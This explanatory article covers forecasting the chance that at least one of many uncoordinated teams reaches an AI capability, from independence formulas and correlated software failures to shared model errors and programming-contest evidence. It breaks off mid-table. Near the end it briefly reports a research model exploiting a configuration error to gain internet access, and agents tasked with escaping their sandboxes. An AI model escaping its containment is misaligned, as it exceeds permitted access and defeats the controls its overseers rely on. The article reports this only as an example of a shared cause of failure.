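# Forecasting progress when many uncoordinated teams pursue the same AI capability

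## What is being forecast when many teams pursue one AI capability?

Forecasting an uncoordinated race means estimating whether, and by when, at least one of several teams working separately will reach a shared goal. In AI, the goal is usually a capability, such as proving research-level theorems or fixing bugs in a large program without human help. Companies, universities and government programs may all work toward it at once, so a forecaster who wants to know when the capability will exist has to assess the whole field rather than any single team.

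A race is uncoordinated when the teams share a goal, but each decides alone which methods to try and how much to spend, and they learn little about each other's plans or failures. General ideas may still circulate freely. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) observed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that open problems and many of the possible ways to attack them are public knowledge. They noted that this also holds, to a lesser extent, in applied work, where individual laboratories and firms keep much of what they know to themselves. Racing teams can therefore draw on the same list of ideas without learning what happened when a rival tried one of them. A team may spend a year on an approach that has already failed for another team, whereas a manager of a coordinated program who saw an approach fail would move its staff to a different one.

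### Team-level chance, expected successes and field-level chance

Suppose ten teams pursue the same capability, each has a 10% chance of reaching it by the end of next year, and their results are independent. Forecasters often confuse three different numbers that describe this race.

The team-level chance is the probability that a particular team reaches the goal by a given date. In the example, it is 10% for every team. The expected number of successes is the average number of teams that would succeed if the same race were run many times. It equals the sum of the team-level chances, which is 1 in this race. The field-level chance is the probability that at least one team reaches the goal by the date, which is 65% in this race.

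An expected number of 1 is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that any team will succeed. In 35% of such races no team succeeds, in 39% exactly one does, in 19% two do, and in the remaining 7% three or more do. The average is still 1 because the races with several winners offset those with none. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives a larger example, in which 50 approaches with a 5% chance each have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success and a 10% chance of producing five or more. The expected number of successes is 2.5, yet about one such project in thirteen produces none.

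Different people need different numbers from this list. An investor in one company needs its team-level chance. A buyer who hopes for competing suppliers needs to know how many teams will succeed. Anyone who has to prepare for the capability, whoever builds it, needs the field-level chance. An analyst who finds that each of the ten laboratories has a low chance of success can wrongly conclude that the capability is unlikely to arrive. The opposite error is to add up the ten chances and conclude that success is certain.

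The chance that a named team will be *first* is smaller than the team-level chance. With ten equal teams, each has a tenth of the 65%, or a 6.5% chance of being first, ignoring ties.

### The formula for independent teams

The field-level chance is easiest to calculate from the probability that every team fails. A team with a 10% chance of success has a 90% chance of failure. If the teams are independent, the chance that two of them both fail is 90% of 90%, or 81%. Each further team multiplies the result by 0.9, so the chance that ten teams all fail is about 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 65%.

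In symbols, let p be the team-level chance and n the number of teams. One team fails with probability 1 - p, all n fail with probability (1 - p)^n, and the field-level chance is

1 - (1 - p)^n.

The table gives its value for several sizes of field.

| Number of teams | 1% each | 5% each | 10% each | 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 89% |
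| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Adding the teams' chances of success gives a good estimate of the field-level chance, the chance that at least one team succeeds, only while the sum is small. Ten teams at 1% each have a field-level chance of 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%. As the sum grows, it increasingly overstates the field-level chance. Ten teams at 10% each, twenty at 5% and a hundred at 1% would all expect one success on average, but their field-level chances are about 63% to 65%.

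Each extra team also adds less to the field's chance of success than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. The first team in the example adds 10 percentage points, and an eleventh would add 3.5. The field's chance passes 50% with seven such teams and 90% with twenty-two.

The table also shows that a small error in estimating each team's chance of success can cause a large error in the field-level forecast. Hardly anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by inspecting a research team, but with ten teams, that difference raises the field-level chance from 40% to 65%.

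### Nelson's parallel projects

This reasoning entered the study of research and development (R&D) through work on military aircraft and missiles. Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organization that studied how the U.S. Air Force developed its weapons. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he asked how many competing projects the Air Force should run toward one objective. His published 1961 article developed the argument with a small numerical example, which Scherer later set out in detail in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011).

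The Air Force wants a new fighter and cannot tell from drawings which design is good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the test reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it reveals a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then develop one good design, or a poor one if none is good. The formula above gives the chance of at least one good design, from which we can calculate the expected cost and time.

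| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month of delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

Developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because having a second often lets the Air Force avoid finishing a poor design. Adding more than two saves further time but raises the cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number is three.

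Nelson thought parallel projects were most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance was large, when planners were very unsure which alternative was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. RAND's other abstract of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* adds that early work must be able to remove much of the uncertainty, and that urgency is a reason to run more projects. His RAND colleague Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies and found that early tests often did remove much of the uncertainty. A preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study, though serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) later studied the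 same choice in actual projects and in simulations, for managers deciding how long to pursue two or more approaches.

Nelson's 1961 article extended the point from one buyer's prototypes to rival inventors. In a line that Scherer quotes, he wrote that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts." That extension makes the model useful to a forecaster. An important difference is that the forecaster has to estimate the number of projects, because nobody chooses it the way the Air Force does in Nelson's model.

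Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out another option, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds a second only if the first proves poor. Building up to three prototypes in sequence would lower the expected cost to $80.4 million but lengthen the expected time to 65.7 months. Uncoordinated teams cannot follow this plan, because they seldom learn promptly that a rival has failed. They work at the same time, which costs more in total and concentrates their chances of success early. In Scherer's 1966 paper, the chance that at least one of ten approaches succeeds, when each has a 20% chance, reaches 89% after one period if they run together, but only after ten periods if they run one after another.

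That 1966 paper gives the formula in its simplest form. Scherer explicitly assumed that every approach has the same chance of success, that each approach's chance is independent of the others, and that one success solves the problem, making any more redundant. He called these assumptions "greatly simplifying" and spent much of the paper relaxing them.

### Where the assumptions fail

A forecaster who applies the formula to an AI race needs equal chances, independence, a known number of teams and a fixed goal.

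Real teams differ in money, staff and methods, so their chances of success are unequal. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the forecaster can multiply each team's own chance of failure instead of using one figure for all. If one team has a 55% chance of success and nine others have 5% each, the average is 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, compared with 65% if every team had a 10% chance. As long as the teams are independent, using the average for every unequal team always underestimates the chance that at least one succeeds.

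The repair requires a separate estimate for every team, and these estimates can be unstable. During the Second World War, U.S. authorities at first supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb. Scherer recounts that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favorites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant in November 1942, and other methods supplied the material. A forecast that the centrifuge would succeed would have been badly wrong, even though the program as a whole succeeded.

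Teams' attempts are not independent when they rely on the same methods or meet the same obstacle. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026), which describes parallel computer searches for RNA molecules, reports that the formula for independent attempts fits easy puzzles but fits hard ones badly, because searches on the hard ones get stuck on the same faults. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proves that when attempts succeed or fail strictly together, the chance that at least one succeeds equals that of the best single attempt. For the ten teams, that would be 10% rather than 65%.

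The number of teams is uncertain because some work in secret and others give up without an announcement.

Finally, the goal changes while the teams are working. Klein studied six fighter aircraft projects that each began with a definite mission, and found that three of the aircraft ended up in quite different roles and four ended up with different engines. AI teams can similarly shift their aims toward whatever their systems turn out to do well.

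### Why the goal needs a resolution rule

A forecaster can define the goal with a resolution rule, a written statement, fixed in advance, of the observation that will settle the question. Without one, "at least one team succeeds" has no definite meaning. Suppose the goal is an AI system that can do a software engineer's job. One team's system passes a well-known programming test. Another team's system completes real assignments, but its computing bill is larger than an engineer's salary. A third team sells a product that its customers praise. Each team can claim success, and two forecasters who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether any team has succeeded.

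A vague goal distorts a forecast for a whole field more than a forecast for a single team. If looser wording raises each team's chance of a plausible claim from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten independent teams has a plausible claim rises from 65% to 89%, even though the technology is the same.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) write in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation for the forecast to have value. They suggest that vague targets may explain why most earlier AI forecasts did poorly. The most common target was machine intelligence in general, for which no measure of progress existed. As a counterexample, they cite the 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that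 a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Chess had a rating scale that everyone accepted, and the forecast didn't depend on which team built the program.

The rule for deciding whether an AI capability has been reached has to name the test, its version and the passing score. The version matters because revising a test can change the result even if the system stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a predicted date has meaning only if the target is defined in measurable terms and the observations are comparable.

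The rule must also specify who verifies a claim. Suppose a test wrongly passes 3% of systems that lack the capability. If ten teams without the capability each submit a system, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 26%. A test that is accurate enough for judging one team may therefore be too weak for judging a whole field, so the forecaster has reason to require an independent repetition of the winning result.

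The rule should also specify how much computing and human help a team may use, and how many attempts it may make. A team that can submit fifty attempts and report the best one has a different chance of success from a team with a single attempt, even if their systems are identical.

A forecasting question also needs a source that is certain to publish the answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that drafts forecasting questions. The instructions require each question to define every key term and name a source that will settle the outcome. One of their examples of a bad question asks whether global AI investment will pass $150 billion according to a report by "Gartner, McKinsey, or similar", which is a problem because such a report might never appear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and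 Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends standard question formats and resolution criteria so that forecasts by different people can be compared.

A rule that counts only the teams that declared the goal at the start can be too narrow to capture what people wanted to know. Only one of Klein's six fighters kept both its planned technology and its planned role. It lost much of its importance, partly because another fighter, begun for a different purpose, already offered about as good a capability. An AI capability can likewise come from a team that was working on something else. A rule for the field-level question should count any system that passes the test, whether or not its makers were on the forecaster's list.

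## Why do teams that work separately fail together?

Teams that don't communicate can still fail for the same reason. If present methods cannot reach a goal, every team that relies on them will fail, however many teams there are. The formula for independent teams leaves out this possibility, so its forecasts can be far too high.

### When the goal may be out of reach

Suppose ten teams each have a 20% chance of reaching a capability by the end of next year. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that present methods can't reach the capability, in which case all ten teams will fail. If present methods can reach it, each team has a 40% chance, independently of the others.

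Each team's chance of success is still 20% (half of 40%), and the expected number of successes is still two, so an analyst who studies a single team will notice no change. But the chance that at least one team succeeds falls from 89% to 50%, because the goal is within reach only half the time. When it is within reach, at least one of the ten teams almost always succeeds.

The effective number of teams measures how much the shared cause takes away. It is the number of independent teams, each with the same team-level chance, that would give the field-level chance that the actual teams have. If p is the team-level chance and F is the field-level chance, the effective number is

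log(1 - F) / log(1 - p).

In the example, F is 49.7% before rounding and p is 20%, which gives 3.1. The ten teams are worth about three independent ones.

| Number of teams | Field-level chance if independent | Field-level chance if the goal may be out of reach | Effective number of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 3.1 |
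| 20 | 99% | 50% | 3.1 |

Adding teams beyond the tenth barely raises the chance that at least one succeeds, because that chance cannot exceed 50% however many teams try. A shared cause can have this effect even when teams' results are only weakly correlated. In the example, the correlation between any two teams' results is only 0.25, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they always match.

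Each failure also lowers the forecast for the teams that are still trying. After one team fails, the chance that the goal was within reach drops from 50% to 37.5%, and every other team's chance of success drops from 20% to 15%. After three failures, the chance that the goal was within reach is 18%. After ten, it is 0.6%, because ten failures are certain if the goal is out of reach and very unlikely if each team had a 40% chance. A success proves that the goal is within reach, so every remaining team's chance rises to 40%. If the teams were independent, one team's result would not change the forecast for the others.

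The 0.6% depends heavily on the assumed 40%. If each team had only a 10% chance of achieving a reachable goal, ten failures would still leave a 26% chance that the goal was within reach. A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a goal is out of reach when everyone expected it to be hard.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers can count how often separately written versions of the same program fail together. We can't count this directly for teams in an AI race, because we can't repeat the race thousands of times. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. Its advocates expected very high reliability because they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on the same input only once in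 a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students in advanced classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which other researchers had already used and Knight and Leveson had corrected. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

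Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the screening would not filter out a common mistake. Twenty-seven passed, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran them on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

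The programs were individually very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times in a million.

The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Under independence, the individual failure rates give the chance that no program fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does, and the remainder is the chance that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on software engineering, puts the expected number of inputs with two or more failures at 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. Exactly two programs failed on 551 inputs, three failed on 343, and eight of the 27 failed on two inputs.

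The excess was 100.51 times the standard deviation that independence implies, which is about 11 inputs. A ratio above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so one university's teaching doesn't explain the shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a particular program from Irvine failed on every one of those inputs too. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could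 be 180 degrees. Other faults belonged to a single program, such as a function that returned no value along one of its paths. Knight and Leveson thought the common faults were generally more obscure than the unique ones. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that programmers tend to go wrong in the same places.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped invent the technique, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the first results appeared.

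The critics argued that students writing programs for a class, without a prescribed development method, had produced careless work, and that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable ones. They also pointed out that the programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. They added that nobody had shown that a stricter method reduces the number of coincident failures.

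Critics also complained that the task was too small to allow real variety. The specification was six pages long, while the one in a later UCLA experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, so it left programmers less room to differ.

The critics also claimed that this later experiment had contradicted the 1986 result. Its researchers removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and found only one identical pair among those faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence.

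The most persuasive part of the reply is a repetition of the experiment. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities. The programs had been developed with a method close to the one the critics favored. The group also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Neither side had run a controlled comparison, so it remained unclear how much a better method might reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than their critics suggested. They said their result held for one problem and might not extend to others, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Their own data support its usefulness. Groups of three programs deciding by majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for groups of three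 would have been about 0.0001%.

### How unequal difficulty links separate teams

Before the experiment was published, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together, even if the programmers had no common training.

Of all the people who might be asked to write a certain program, let θ(x) be the proportion whose program would fail on input x. The higher θ(x) is, the more difficult the input. If we choose two of these people at random and independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)², so their failures on that particular input are independent.

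The dependence appears when we average over all inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee therefore proved that the programs fail independently only under this very unlikely condition.

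The effect can be large even when difficult inputs are rare. Suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If the programs' failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but here they fail together on one in ten thousand.

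The same equation describes the race in which the goal may be out of reach, with the possible states of the world in place of the inputs. A team's chance of failure is 100% if the goal is out of reach and 60% if it is within reach. If these two states are equally likely, the average is 80% and the variance is 0.04. Two teams therefore both fail with a probability of 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, instead of the 64% expected if their failures were independent. With ten teams, the correlation lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 89% to 50%.

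A real goal has only one difficulty, but the forecaster doesn't know what it is, and that uncertainty alone is enough to make the teams' outcomes dependent in the forecast. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that the randomness in such models can represent an observer's lack of knowledge as well as chance in the world. Uncertainty about the difficulty also affects forecasts of when the first team will succeed.

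### Why different methods help

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programmers who use different methods. As Salako and Strigini explain, an input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. A covariance replaces the variance in the equation, and it measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs written with different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

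This affects how a forecaster should count teams. In every row of the table below, there are ten teams, and each has a 20% chance of reaching the goal overall. In the first three rows, each method has a 50% chance of being able to reach the goal, and a team using a method that can has a 40% chance of reaching it.

| How the ten teams are spread | Field-level chance | Effective number of teams |
|---|---|---|
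| All ten use one method | 50% | 3.1 |
| Five use each of two methods, and the methods' prospects are independent | 71% | 5.5 |
| Five use each of two methods, and exactly one of the methods can work | 92% | 11.4 |
| All ten teams are independent | 89% | 10.0 |

The field's chance of success therefore depends on how teams are spread across methods as well as on how many teams there are. If one of two methods is certain to work but nobody knows which, a field split between them is slightly more likely to succeed than ten independent teams. Real teams may not split this way, since rivals sometimes copy one another's choices.

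Salako and Strigini also considered programmers who are only partly isolated. The teams may have attended similar schools, used the same reference books or received the same corrections to their specification. Such influences can make the teams repeat a mistake, but they can also improve every team's work. Correcting a faulty specification, for example, removes an error from every program but may also steer all the programmers toward one view of the problem. In an AI race, a published discovery could likewise raise every team's chance of success and make their results more alike.

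Their main example is a safety system with two programs, which works as long as at least one program does. This resembles a race between teams more closely than majority voting does, because a field also needs only one team to succeed.

### Programs written by language models

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs with little human help, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

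Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but still far too large to be due to chance.

Switching to another company's coding system often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of faulty programs from different systems, and in 87 of the 158 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A less common group of faults came from the specification's ambiguous description of an angle. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of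 the common faults in 1986 came from the specification's wording, so this finding gives some support to people who suspected that it was a cause.

Majority voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed 131 times per million inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. Ron and colleagues used only one specification and one program from each combination of system, model and language, so the exact numbers would probably change in another run.

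Both experiments show that separately written programs share failures, but neither reproduces a race toward a difficult goal. In both 1986 and 2026, several programs never failed, so every input got at least one right answer. Forecasters are usually more interested in goals that no team has reached.

### Shared mistakes between different models

Evidence from a wider range of questions suggests that language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On a Stanford University leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figures were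 42% and 13%.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, the leading laboratories' failures may overlap the most. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, because good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

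Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that can be read as a field-level forecast. Up to twenty firms screened the same applicants for the same job, each using a language model picked at random from a set of twenty, and each firm interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had chosen independently. The twenty firms therefore gave an applicant about the same chance of at least one interview as five or six independent firms would have. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant is a poor choice for every firm, and some arose because firms happened to draw the same model. A forecaster faces the same mixture, because teams may share a blind spot or the goal may be hard for everyone.

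*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. For a race with a reliable test of success, the 98.4% is the relevant figure, because only one team needs to succeed and the test would identify it.

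The models found some of the same questions difficult. All fifteen failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 62. If each model had been right only half the time and their mistakes had been independent, all fifteen would have failed together on about one question in 33,000.

Forecasts by language models show a similar overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The study compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. The comparison probably exaggerates how similar the models are, because an unexpected event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. GPT-4o is also an old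 model.

All of these studies examine finished models, whereas a forecaster wants to know about the laboratories that will build the next ones. When models make the same mistakes, there is reason to suspect that the same obstacles will stop different laboratories. But a forecaster can't tell from those mistakes how many independent teams a group of laboratories is equivalent to.

### Searches that get stuck in the same place

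*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes a hundred computer searches running at once, each looking for an RNA sequence that folds into a required shape. This comes closer to a race, since each design puzzle is solved as soon as one search succeeds.

On hard puzzles, where the formula that assumes independence failed, the searches kept arriving at the same nearly correct designs. In one case, the seven leading sequences looked reasonably varied, differing from each other in about 3% to 10% of their positions, but all seven had exactly the same faults, four missing connections and one unwanted one. Tristan Cazenave, who wrote the program, concluded that comparing sequences was the wrong way to measure variety.

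He changed the program so that the searches shared their best designs but kept only one design for each distinct set of faults. On one puzzle, the run without this rule got down to five wrong connections after 22 minutes and was still there more than five hours later. The run with the rule was slower at first but got down to two in about two and a half hours.

These are single runs on a few puzzles, and Cazenave doesn't report how closely the formula fitted the easy ones. His searches were also copies of one algorithm, so they had far more in common than rival laboratories do. Still, his result suggests that a second laboratory adds little to the chance of success if it is stuck on the same problem as the first, even if its staff and products are different. A forecaster who can learn where each team is stuck should therefore count the distinct obstacles before counting the teams.

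### What AI laboratories have in common

AI laboratories share methods, chips, data, staff and regulation, and each of these can link their results in a different way.

A shared method matters most when nobody knows whether it can reach the goal. If nearly every laboratory hopes to get there by training larger language models, they are like the ten teams in the first example, and having many of them does little to reduce the chance that all will fail. Shared training data has a similar effect. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training text among the likely reasons models from different companies made the same programming mistakes.

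When several laboratories depend on one chip supplier, a shortage or a late product will delay them all, but it won't make the goal impossible. Staff who studied at the same universities, or who move between laboratories, may carry the same blind spots. They also spread successful ideas, which makes it more likely that several teams will succeed together.

Regulation can stop many teams on the same day. If there is a 10% chance that governments will halt all the relevant work until the deadline, the chance that at least one team succeeds by then cannot exceed 90%. A halt in one country is a weaker shared cause of failure because teams elsewhere can continue.

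A forecaster can account for shared causes of failure by listing a few scenarios, estimating the teams' chances in each, and weighting the results by how likely each scenario is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the goal is out of reach and a further 10% chance that a general halt prevents any success. In the remaining 70% of cases, ten teams work independently. If each team has a 20% chance overall, it has about a 29% chance in those cases. At least one team then succeeds in about 97% of them, or 68% of all cases. Five fully independent teams, each with a 20% chance, would have about the same chance of at least one success.

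The scenarios should distinguish events that stop one laboratory from events that stop them all. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company announced on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after a pause of 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

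OpenAI's 11-day pause hardly changes the chance that some laboratory will reach a goal by the end of the following year, but the flaws it found during the pause could affect other laboratories too. When it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, they discovered unknown flaws in open-source software. The company also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many common web programs use. Any laboratory that runs the same software could have the same weakness, and a serious escape at one of them might lead several to stop at once. The risk hadn't clearly passed when OpenAI resumed training. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety, had found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified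 the repairs.

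## What does rivalry do to effort and to the variety of attempts?

The calculations so far assume that each team's chance of success stays the same when another team joins the race. But a new rival can make the existing teams work harder or discourage them, and it can change which methods they try. Economists distinguish two effects. The parallel-path effect is the gain in the best result from having more separate attempts, as when the Air Force built a second prototype in Nelson's example. The incentive effect is the change in each team's effort when it has more rivals, which can be positive or negative.

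A small loss of effort can cancel the benefit of an extra attempt. In the earlier example of ten independent teams with a 10% chance each, an eleventh team raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 65% to 69% if nobody's effort changes. But if its arrival leaves all eleven teams with a 9.1% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 65%. Even doubling the field to twenty teams would add nothing if each team's chance fell to 5.1%.

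### Software contests with more and fewer rivals

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects in 9,661 contests on 645 problems. TopCoder, a company that organizes programming competitions, held the contests between 2001 and 2007. Several hundred programmers typically entered an event. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of at most 20 people and gave every room the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. An automatic test checked the programs, and faster correct solutions earned more points. Programmers competed mainly against others in their room, because rank within the room decided who won any prize. Each contest in the study is one room's work on one problem.

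TopCoder tried to put 20 competitors in every room, but entrants rarely came in exact multiples of 20 and some who had signed up didn't appear, so 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20. The absentees hadn't seen the problems or learned who their rivals would be, so the number in a room was largely a matter of chance. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms that had the same problem but different numbers of competitors, after adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings.

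The table gives the estimated change in points when a room had one more competitor. The average score was 283.

| | All problems | Problems from one domain | Problems that combine several domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | -4.6 | -8.1 | -2.3 |
| Best score in the room | -0.9 | -5.5 | +2.2 |

The average score fell by 4.6 points with each extra competitor, so a room of 20 would average about 23 points (8%) less than a room of 15. Scores fell throughout the distribution, by 1.7 points at the median and 9.4 points at the 90th percentile. The share of incorrect solutions rose by about a third of a percentage point per competitor, though this estimate is less precise.

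The best score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. If the number of attempts made no difference, the best score should have fallen along with the other high scores. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that more attempts roughly made up for each competitor's weaker performance.

Extra competitors improved the best score only when the problem combined several of TopCoder's sixteen knowledge domains, such as geometry and graph theory. Problems from a single domain usually had a standard solution. One such problem was to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy involved geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 wrote a program that passed, and one participant remarked that almost everybody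 had solved it differently. As Nelson argued, extra attempts help most when the best approach is uncertain.

Extra rivals also discouraged competitors less on problems that combined domains. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the net gain is small, and Boudreau and colleagues didn't test it separately. Each extra competitor would raise the best score by 2.2 points, so five would raise it by about 11.

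Boudreau and colleagues inferred effort from scores, so the drop in larger rooms could have other causes. The average fell by almost the same amount, 4.7 points, in scores recorded before competitors could win points by breaking a rival's program, so having more people looking for mistakes probably doesn't explain most of the drop. The average also fell in contests without cash prizes, so money alone doesn't explain the effect.

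The contests differ from an AI race in more important ways. A programmer with 75 minutes can't hire staff or buy more computing power in response to a rival. And comparing contests with 15 and 20 competitors gives little evidence about what happens when a third laboratory joins two others.

### When competitors share unfinished work

The programmers could see who had submitted a solution, but they couldn't read a rival's code until the programming phase ended. In a field experiment published in 2015, Boudreau and Lakhani tested what happens when competitors can read each other's unfinished work. TopCoder members had two weeks to write a program that analyzes genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. The researchers randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups with similar skill ratings.

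One group worked without sharing and saw only the scores and rankings. In a second group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group began sharing after the first week. Each group competed for $2,000, but where competitors shared their work, half the prize money went to people whose earlier programs the top five said they had used.

| | No sharing | Sharing in the second week | Sharing throughout |
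|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
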